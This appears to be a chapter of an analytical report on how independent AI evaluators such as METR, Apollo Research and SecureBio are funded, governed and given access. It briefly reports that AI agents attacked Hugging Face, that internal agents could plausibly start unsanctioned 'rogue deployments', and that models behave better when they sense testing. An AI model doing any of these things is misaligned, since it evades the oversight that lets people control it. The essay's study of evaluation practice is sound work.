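Apollo gained another set of interested parties in January 2026, when it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had handled its legal and financial affairs, to become a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It had seen growing demand for its research and tests and thought it would struggle to meet this demand as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it intended to help build and shape.

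The new company has a research side and a separate product team. The product team sells what Apollo calls AGI safety products, beginning with tools that watch and control AI agents as they write code. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Donors still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Apollo now also has investors, as well as customers for both its tests and its software.

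The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round (a young company's first substantial sale of stock). The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that its investors understood and supported its mission, and that the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted to put in more than it was willing to take.

The change raised a concern that investors would profit from research donors had funded at a nonprofit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move, and the new company bought that property from the nonprofit at the appraised price. The nonprofit's remaining money is to go to related purposes, such as building the field of evaluations, though Apollo hadn't settled the details. Apollo says it had told foundations all along that it might convert and had discussed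 the possibility publicly since 2023.

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats" to protect its purpose from commercial pressure. The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and a special mandate lets them put the mission above other considerations. When Apollo announced this, the board had three members, so only one, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a mission director. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI development going dangerously fast.

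If a board decides by simple majority, one director out of three can be outvoted, and so can two out of six. Kokotajlo can argue, put his objections on record and resign publicly, and his prominence would make a resignation damaging to Apollo. But unless his mandate includes a veto, he can't stop the other directors from dropping an unprofitable line of research, for example.

Kokotajlo's appointment also shows that a director can be independent of a company's money without being independent of the safety camp. He is one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI. He is a good choice for keeping Apollo working on extreme risks, but his presence would do little to reassure someone who suspects that Apollo exaggerates them.

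Apollo's conflict of interest policy rules out grants and investments from companies it tests, but doesn't mention selling software to them. Apollo said it would first offer its monitoring product to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Some of those companies could also be its testing clients, and a large software contract might be worth more to Apollo than the test. For much the same reason, many countries restrict the consulting services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit.

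Software sales could also give Apollo a reason to overstate the risks of AI, because a company that sells protection against misbehaving AI agents does better when customers worry about them. Its testing fees, by contrast, give it a reason to keep the developer happy. These pressures might partly cancel out, but not reliably, since a report can be both too gentle about one company and too alarming about AI in general.

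### The same offer to both

A hypothetical case helps compare the two sets of rules. An AI company called Brightwater wants an outside test for deceptive behaviour before it releases a model. It offers METR and Apollo each $300,000 for three weeks' work, another $100,000 if the model passes, a $1 million grant for research of the evaluator's choice, and free tokens. One of the testers who would normally do the work owns Brightwater shares.

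| Part of the offer | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 fee | Declines, but may do the test without payment | Accepts, if this is a fair market price |
| $100,000 more if the model passes | Declines | Declines, because the payment depends on the result |
| $1 million research grant | Declines | Declines, because it is outside the testing contract |
| Free tokens | Accepts | Not covered by its published rules |
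| Tester with Brightwater shares | Reduces the conflict if possible and discloses what remains | Takes the tester off the evaluation |

Both would refuse the bonus and the grant, which look most like bribes, and would disagree only about the ordinary fee.

METR's refusal removes a reason to be lenient. Brightwater can't punish it financially for an unfavorable report, except by cutting off the tokens, and METR doesn't need to think about whether it will be hired again. But someone still has to pay the testers for three weeks, so the charity's donors would in effect be giving a rich company a free service. METR would have to ask whether the test was a good use of their money, and donors who gave because they fear losing control of AI will probably prefer some tests to others. Some of them might move on to another cause if report after report found nothing to worry about, which could give METR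 a reason to look for danger.

Apollo's fee covers its costs, so it can run the test even if no donor is interested in Brightwater's model. Because the price is fixed, Apollo earns the same whether the model passes or fails. The pressure to please Brightwater comes later, when the company chooses a tester for its next model. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so each client matters a lot. If Apollo had five such clients paying equal amounts, offending one could cost it a fifth of its testing income, compared with 0.2% for a firm with 500 equal clients.

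Neither organization's rules deal with every kind of bias, and it isn't obvious which bias is worse. Apollo's fee is probably the bigger worry for someone who thinks AI companies play down danger, while METR's donors are the bigger worry for someone who thinks the safety camp exaggerates it. An independent fund could partly avoid both problems if all AI companies had to pay into it and it assigned the testers, but whoever ran it would need to be impartial.

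### The charge that METR depends on Anthropic

The best-known attack on METR's funding came in September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. In a long post on X, the newsletter writer Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation of what he called the "Anthropic Network". He claimed that METR couldn't assess Anthropic independently because its funding depended on Anthropic's success. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which reported the claims without verifying them.

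Bass argues that METR can't risk damaging Anthropic because many of METR's funders would fail if the company did. According to Bass, Moskovitz put his Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, where it grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and Good Ventures pays for most of the organizations around Anthropic. Bass adds that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, and concludes that these donors are paying both to frighten the public about AI and to supply the remedy.

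The first step is mostly right. In reply to the charge, Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds the shares, but their value is uncertain. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, the stake would be worth at most about $7.7 billion, whereas Bass presents the figure as a minimum. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't settle the value, because it groups private investments into general categories and doesn't list Anthropic by name.

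The link from Good Ventures to METR is the weakest part of Bass's argument. He says that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but the text of his post doesn't identify any grants to METR. The documented grants from 2022 went to its parent, and METR has since named many other funding sources. The evidence of funding is much better for the Tarbell Center. Protos found $3.7 million in two direct awards from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says donors don't control its journalism.

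Bass probably also exaggerates what would happen if Anthropic failed. Good Ventures reported assets of $10.1 billion in that tax filing, including hundreds of public stocks. A collapse in Anthropic's value could make the foundation much poorer and force it to cut grants, but wouldn't necessarily ruin it. Moskovitz was already a major philanthropist before his Anthropic shares were worth billions.

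METR's record is another difficulty for Bass. METR faulted one of Anthropic's risk reports four months before his post and has criticized the company again since, which would be unusual for an organization that couldn't risk upsetting Anthropic. Bass could answer that alarming reports help the safety network too, since they bring in money and encourage regulation. But then METR's reports couldn't test his accusation, because he could take a mild one as evidence that METR was protecting Anthropic and a harsh one as evidence that it was feeding the panic.

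Replies from the donors' side addressed only part of the charge. Moskovitz wrote that he got "no personal benefit" from the shares. That answers the suspicion that he is using charity to enrich himself, but Bass's main point was that grant recipients benefit when the foundation grows. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. This is accurate, since Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, its founding partner, but it does little to show that Coefficient's grantees are unaffected by Anthropic's share price.

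A more modest version of the worry is harder to dismiss. A foundation that owns a lot of Anthropic stock has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so organizations that hope for its grants may become a little more sympathetic to the company without anyone telling them to. Research funded by drug companies raises a similar concern. METR's ban on gifts from company employees wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover a foundation that holds an AI company's shares. On the available records, the worry applies more clearly to Apollo than to METR, because Apollo received grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

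### Holden Karnofsky's ties

Bass's argument is about money, but Holden Karnofsky also personally connects the funder, Open Philanthropy, to Anthropic and METR. He co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (Dario Amodei's sister), and was an unpaid advisor to METR.

METR's web page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that Karnofsky has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. It now describes him as a former advisor with no current affiliation, but an earlier version listed him as a current advisor while he was also Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. So for a time he advised METR while helping to set a major funder's direction and standing to gain financially from two of the companies METR evaluated.

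He had a conflict of interest even though METR didn't pay him, because he had a reason to want Anthropic and OpenAI to do well and may have had some influence over METR. This was more serious than a salary from METR, which would have given him a reason to want METR to do well. An advisor usually has no vote and needn't see confidential results, so his influence could have been anything from considerable to almost none. Nothing in METR's account of his role suggests that he took part in an assessment of either company.

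When Karnofsky moved to a role without authority over grants, he said that people would have to judge his conflict of interest for themselves. He also argued that almost all the policies he favoured would lower the value of the shares if they affected it at all, and said that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his. These views make a simple financial motive less plausible, but they also make him a much clearer example of the safety camp's shared concern. His support for a pause would do little to reassure a critic who suspected METR, which he advises, of being too alarmed.

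METR disclosed the marriage and the financial interest while he was an advisor and kept the disclosure up after he left. Disclosure doesn't prevent a conflict of interest, but it let outsiders examine this one. Several people in the effective altruism movement had raised the marriage and the grants to METR's parent long before Bass's post. One of them thought METR didn't deserve to be called independent but couldn't think of an organization better placed to do the work.

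### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, has a much more direct financial tie to OpenAI, a company it evaluates. The OpenAI Foundation gave it $17.2 million in 2026, slightly more than METR's share of the Audacious award. The foundation is legally distinct from the company but owns about a quarter of it, and their boards are almost identical.

SecureBio relies on a division between its two main teams. The grant pays for its detection team, which looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs, while the other team evaluates AI models. The teams have separate leaders and budgets, and the foundation has no formal control over what either says about OpenAI. The foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure the grant wouldn't influence the evaluations.

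In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, SecureBio's AI team evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then solved a closely related problem, giving the user much of the information anyway. SecureBio published this finding even though the team's leaders knew about the grant. Publishing could have cost the organization more than $17 million, so this is fairly good evidence of independence. But it is only one case, and it can't rule out a gradual softening over several years, which SecureBio's own staff consider the more likely danger.

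OpenAI also covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 evaluation. This is in one respect a closer tie than the grant, because the money goes to the people doing the test. SecureBio also accepts donations from Anthropic employees, which METR would now refuse. Apollo's policy would rule out a grant like SecureBio's from the OpenAI company, but leaves unclear whether a legally separate foundation counts as the same organization. The SecureBio employee who publicly described the grant has promised to speak up, and to resign if necessary, should anyone use the detection money to pressure the AI team.

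## Independence from the companies being tested

An evaluator can refuse an AI company's money and still depend on the company for access. Outsiders usually need a company's permission to test a model it hasn't released, so the two sides negotiate terms. These terms affect what the evaluator can find out and how much of it the public gets to read.

### How an evaluation is negotiated

The evaluator and the company must first agree on what the evaluator will examine. The work often starts from a claim the company has already made about a model's abilities or safeguards, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. They also agree on which version of the model to test, what internal information the evaluator will get and how long the tests can take. Some evaluators have had less than a week before a model's release, and others more than 20 working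 days. A company can influence the outcome at this stage without editing the report, because an evaluator with four days will run fewer tests and miss more.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final version of the model and another that it called "railfree". It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its software and answered questions about its internal practices.

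The next step is a confidentiality agreement. Companies want to protect their trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private. If a company saw the questions in advance, it could train its model on them, and a good score would mean little. Keeping them private is hard when the model runs on the company's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there.

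During testing, evaluators depend on the company for practical help. They may need permission to run the model thousands of times a day, or an engineer to tell them whether a strange result is a bug.

The company then usually sees a draft. It may only have the right to correct errors and remove secrets, or the evaluator may need its approval for the whole text. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, METR (2026) disclosed in a "note on independence" at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had "required review and approval of this post." An engineer could check a draft for trade secrets, but communications staff also protect the company's reputation. If a company with a right of approval insists on a change the evaluator disagrees with, the evaluator must either accept it or not publish.

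### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The pilot study covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such a deployment hard to shut down.

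Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information, such as how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The study was also scheduled around a period of time instead of a product launch, so METR didn't have to finish before a company's release date.

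A company could still influence the report by withdrawing. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without any public announcement. Suppose ten companies joined a study on these terms, and three withdrew after the evaluator found serious problems at each of them. The public would read about seven fairly careful companies and never learn about the other three. In METR's study, four of the leading developers stayed to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option to withdraw could have affected the report even if no company used it, because METR knew while writing that an unhappy company could leave.

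Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It left other redactions unmarked, including some of interesting supporting details. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

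METR was unusually frank about its restraint, writing that it offered the silent exit and didn't contest more redactions partly because its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably helped get four competitors to take part, but a legislator or customer might well want to know which was the most careless.

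In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Careful researchers drop weak and marginal claims all the time, so this is a smaller concession than it may seem. But if METR was less strict with weak claims that made a company look good, the report makes the companies look slightly better than it should, even if every sentence in it is true.

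METR stood by its conclusions despite these pressures and called the pilot an excellent step towards assessments that others could repeat. It also wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments. A commenter on METR's summary was less impressed and thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

The commenter seems right about the pilot. Any of the companies would have lost little by leaving, while METR would have lost part of its study. The better terms also hadn't become standard, since OpenAI had a right of approval over the GPT-5.6 Sol summary only five weeks later. But METR has some leverage, because few organizations can do this work credibly, and a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains little from an evaluator nobody trusts. METR also published its critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research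 in the same month as the *Frontier Risk Report*, so its need for good relations with companies doesn't always stop it from criticizing them publicly.

In a progress report to its supporters for March to June 2026, METR called the study "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". It linked to the full report but didn't mention the silent exit or the omitted claims.

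### What METR's staff can't discuss

METR's confidentiality policy has six levels, from public information to information that only a particular team may see. It covers METR's funding, access to unreleased models, relationships with AI companies and policy work. The strictest rules apply to unreleased models. Only researchers directly involved may know what such a model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows its real name.

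METR tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, such as that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to a certain level of ability, because a statement like this from someone who has seen unreleased models could reveal what those models can do. Staff must also be careful about saying that METR doesn't have access to something, because listeners could work out by elimination what it does have access to. Even a forecast on a public prediction market could reveal inside knowledge. New employees practise with mock questioning.

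Suppose a METR researcher finds that an unreleased model from Brightwater, the hypothetical company, is far better at working unsupervised than any model on the market. A journalist asks her whether AI progress is slowing down. The published results suggest it is, but she knows they are out of date. She can't tell the journalist this, so she must either give a misleading answer or decline to comment.

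METR's confidentiality rules protect companies from gossip, but they also restrain anyone at METR who might want to campaign. A researcher who supported a bill would break the rules by leaking an alarming test result the week before the vote. But METR can also classify its policy work as confidential, so the public record of that work may be incomplete.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

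The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July 2026, the day after METR published its proposal for such investigations. They had planned to stay two days. After they asked how OpenAI had compiled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and eventually gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators had seven questions to answer, about matters such as the agents' actions and reasoning. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore couldn't assess how well the company had responded.

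METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. The investigators needed the access partly because they couldn't read all the records themselves and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, as saying the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones saw this as a reason to doubt the study was complete. The investigators had described the problem in their own report.

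OpenAI agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them with curly brackets. Readers can follow the argument, but they can't check whether a paraphrase makes an agent sound more or less sinister than the original wording did.

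OpenAI also commented on more than confidential details. The investigators say they responded by making corrections and by changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such changes can be reasonable, but unlike a redacted sentence, a softened paragraph leaves no gap for readers to notice.

The investigators said they were cautious because their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in the future. This concern affected their judgement when they were drafting, editing and discussing redactions, but they stood by their main claims and conclusions.

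Fear of catastrophe may have made the evaluators gentler in this case, although critics of the safety camp often suspect that it leads evaluators to exaggerate. An evaluator who thinks outside investigations could help prevent a disaster has a reason to make the first one bearable for the company, even if they are unpaid and don't want another contract. A pure science arbiter would answer the seven questions without worrying about whether the next company would agree to an investigation.

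### Apollo's case for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation is meant to last for months, but METR tried a shorter version in early 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, at the suggestion of an Anthropic staff member.

On 29 September, Apollo Research published a more general case for the idea, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which criticizes the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, which can be long before the public gets it. The Hugging Face attack happened at this stage, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, including whether the company monitors every use and how it reacts to a warning. A tester who has only the model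 can't check these things. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

The principles that Apollo Research published the next day focus on checking specific claims by companies. A company might claim, for instance, that its training didn't reward a model for undermining human control. The evaluator would examine the training records and tell the public whether they supported the claim. This is a narrower job than deciding whether the company is "safe", and it makes it easier for others to see what the evaluator did and didn't check.

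Companies may worry that an evaluator with this much access will expose their secrets. In an earlier argument for outside review of training, Apollo Research answered that a third party could study the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. It also thought specialists could build expertise on scheming by working with several developers, but only if outside review became normal practice instead of something one cooperative company chose to allow.

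Apollo was describing a gap in testing, but it was also recommending embedded evaluators, a service it hoped to provide. If AI companies came to regard such evaluators as necessary, Apollo would probably get more work. This interest doesn't make its reasons worse, and METR had argued well before the incident that models can be dangerous before their public release.

AI companies had already accepted the idea by then, at least in public. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

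### The pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with the research organizations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will also list the questions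 it couldn't assess.

Apollo disclosed many limits on its access. It can examine only the models, periods and claims it has agreed on with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest names. If an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

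Apollo also can't freely publish what employees tell it. For example, it can report an engineer's informal remark that her team skipped a safety test only if OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The same applies to redactions, which may include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

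The terms differ considerably between the four organizations.

| Organization | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
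| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's arrangement looks more like technical help for OpenAI than independent assessment, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

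Several researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Balesni and welcomes the pilots, but objects that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices.

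OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise. Even Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI and so has a conflict of interest, went further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors investigate. By this standard, hardly any evaluation that AI companies have allowed so far would count as independent. Apollo's terms are still better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how OpenAI's redactions affected them.

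### Whether working inside a company makes evaluators more neutral

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may start to adopt its point of view. They get to know its engineers, hear the reasons for each shortcut and may feel that a harsh report would be a betrayal. Bank supervisors who work on site have the same problem, and some authorities rotate them for this reason. Evaluators might also hope for a job at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually means a delay before someone can move between an assessor and the organization it assesses. Such rules can address conflicts involving jobs and shares, but not friendships between evaluators and the company's staff.

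Evaluators who know little about a company rely more on their prior beliefs. Suppose a company says its training never rewarded a model for deceiving people. An outside evaluator who trusts the company will probably believe this, and one who fears losing control of AI will probably doubt it. An embedded evaluator can read the training records. If the records are good enough, a trusting evaluator and a worried one should reach similar conclusions, and the worried one may even find something reassuring. Good access can therefore make an evaluator less dependent on the safety camp's beliefs, even though it also creates closer ties with the company.

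Better evidence helps the public only if people trust the evaluator's account of it. When a company redacts that evidence, a sceptical reader has little besides the evaluator's reputation by which to judge the account, and may reasonably look at the evaluator's donors, directors and views on catastrophe. The evaluator's membership of the safety camp could then matter more to readers, even though the better evidence had made it matter less to the assessment itself.

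One partial solution is to let somebody else see the full evidence. Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee is meant to be independent of OpenAI's management, but the foundation's board is almost identical to the company's.

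## How evaluators report findings that others will use in argument

An evaluator that is free to publish still has to choose a title, a main chart and a one-sentence summary, and many readers will see nothing else. Its opinions could influence these choices as well as its choice of tests. METR published notes on how it handles this problem in August 2025, shortly after one of its studies produced a surprising result that it expected people to misread.

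### The developer trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster at their ordinary work. They recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their project, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

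Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. Defining the tasks before assignment matters because people with AI tools may write longer code or split one job into several, which looks like more output. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used early-2025 Claude models in the code editor Cursor.

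The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the researchers corrected for the tasks with AI being slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts.

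Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked background knowledge that the developers had never written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Some of these explanations apply mainly to experienced developers working on mature software. The researchers therefore warned readers not to conclude that AI tools fail to help programmers in general, since someone starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code might benefit a lot. They also warned against assuming that future models would slow down even these developers, and thought that using the existing models better might have helped.

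### Choosing the headline

In its notes, METR described two extreme ways of reporting such a result. It could tell readers only the lesson it believes is right. This prevents foreseeable misreadings, but it spreads METR's mistakes if those beliefs are wrong, and METR admitted that its views are surely often wrong in systematic ways. Or it could publish the data without interpretation and let readers decide. METR's views then do less damage, but hurried readers will probably misunderstand the data, and people who know less about the study will write the summaries.

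In reporting the trial, METR mainly had to decide what to call the central chart. It considered building the title around "Developers Overestimate Speedup" because it had stronger evidence that the developers were too optimistic than that AI had slowed them down. The range of plausible slowdowns reached nearly to zero but stayed far from the developers' forecasts. METR also thought the optimism was more likely than the slowdown to appear in other settings.

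METR openly gave another reason to be wary of emphasizing the slowdown. Many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared. They feared people would take the result to mean that AI wasn't very capable. So the title that was easiest to defend statistically also suited the staff's beliefs, and even METR might have found it hard to tell which reason made the title attractive.

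METR started with the title "AI Slows Down Developers" and added details to the title and subtitle, such as the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people and tasks. It chose this starting point because it considered the slowdown "a real, measured effect" that deserved clear communication, especially since the result was in some tension with its own earlier research.

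The extra detail may have helped with some of the coverage. Among the stories METR listed for its supporters, Reuters wrote about "some experienced" developers and Ars Technica about open-source developers. But according to The Indian Express, AI sceptics still seized on the study as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype.

METR ended its notes with some firmer principles. It tries not to sacrifice accuracy for clicks, and it doesn't want to create tests it considers meaningless just because they would provoke strong emotions. It thinks "advocacy-shaped" communication can have a place, but generally puts accuracy, integrity and rigour first, even if this reduces its influence. METR is partly rejecting one style of communication here. It doesn't deny its staff's worries about AI, which it had mentioned a few paragraphs earlier, and it doesn't say whether it supports particular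 laws.

### How much the slowdown proves about neutrality

People who want governments to act quickly on AI usually need others to believe that AI is improving fast. METR's study in which AI made skilled programmers slower gives their opponents an argument, but METR published it anyway, under a title that made the finding hard to miss. This is fair evidence that METR doesn't hide results that contradict its staff's expectations.

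Prominently publishing such a result is stronger evidence of neutrality if a biased organization would have been unlikely to do so. Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be neutral or a stealth advocate. She guesses that a neutral evaluator would publish the result prominently 95% of the time, and a stealth advocate 40% of the time, since even an advocate might want a reputation for honesty or worry that a participant would disclose the result. Her confidence that METR is neutral should then rise from 50% to about 70% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)). If she thinks a stealth advocate would have published it prominently only 10% of the time, her confidence should rise to about 90%.

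An organization that publishes everything it finds can still look only where it expects danger. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI safety researcher who now works at METR, told The Indian Express that METR picks the questions about AI and its risks whose answers it thinks would be most valuable to the world. "And then the answers are what they are," she added.

The trial fits this description. In the report to its supporters, METR presented it under the heading "Early warning for AI R&D acceleration", because it wants to know early if AI starts to speed up AI development. METR called the slowdown a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting and said the method was promising for detecting acceleration later. It could therefore accept the result and still worry that AI might come to speed up AI development.

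### What later studies found

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
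| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither estimate clearly establishes a speedup. METR still thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggested, mainly because the study was missing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

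METR had also made the study less attractive by cutting the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the improvement and began redesigning the experiment.

As with the first trial, other people made the result sound more certain than it was. The blogger Bowley corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026). The Indian Express reported that METR now thought the real speedup was probably about 20%, but left out the wide range and the missing developers.

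Some of METR's other work also makes AI look less useful than its test scores suggest. METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of tasks from the first trial, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that recent agents write to pass a well-known benchmark. But in a July post on the same list, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents had plausibly made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on how much more code the company's staff were producing.

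METR seems to have remembered how badly the developers judged their own speed. When it studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR's own estimate was a twofold acceleration.

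### The time-horizon chart

METR's most famous result is easier to exaggerate in the other direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR times skilled people on tasks that are mostly about software and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to find the task length, in human working time, at which a model would succeed half the time. The AI usually finishes much faster than the human. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

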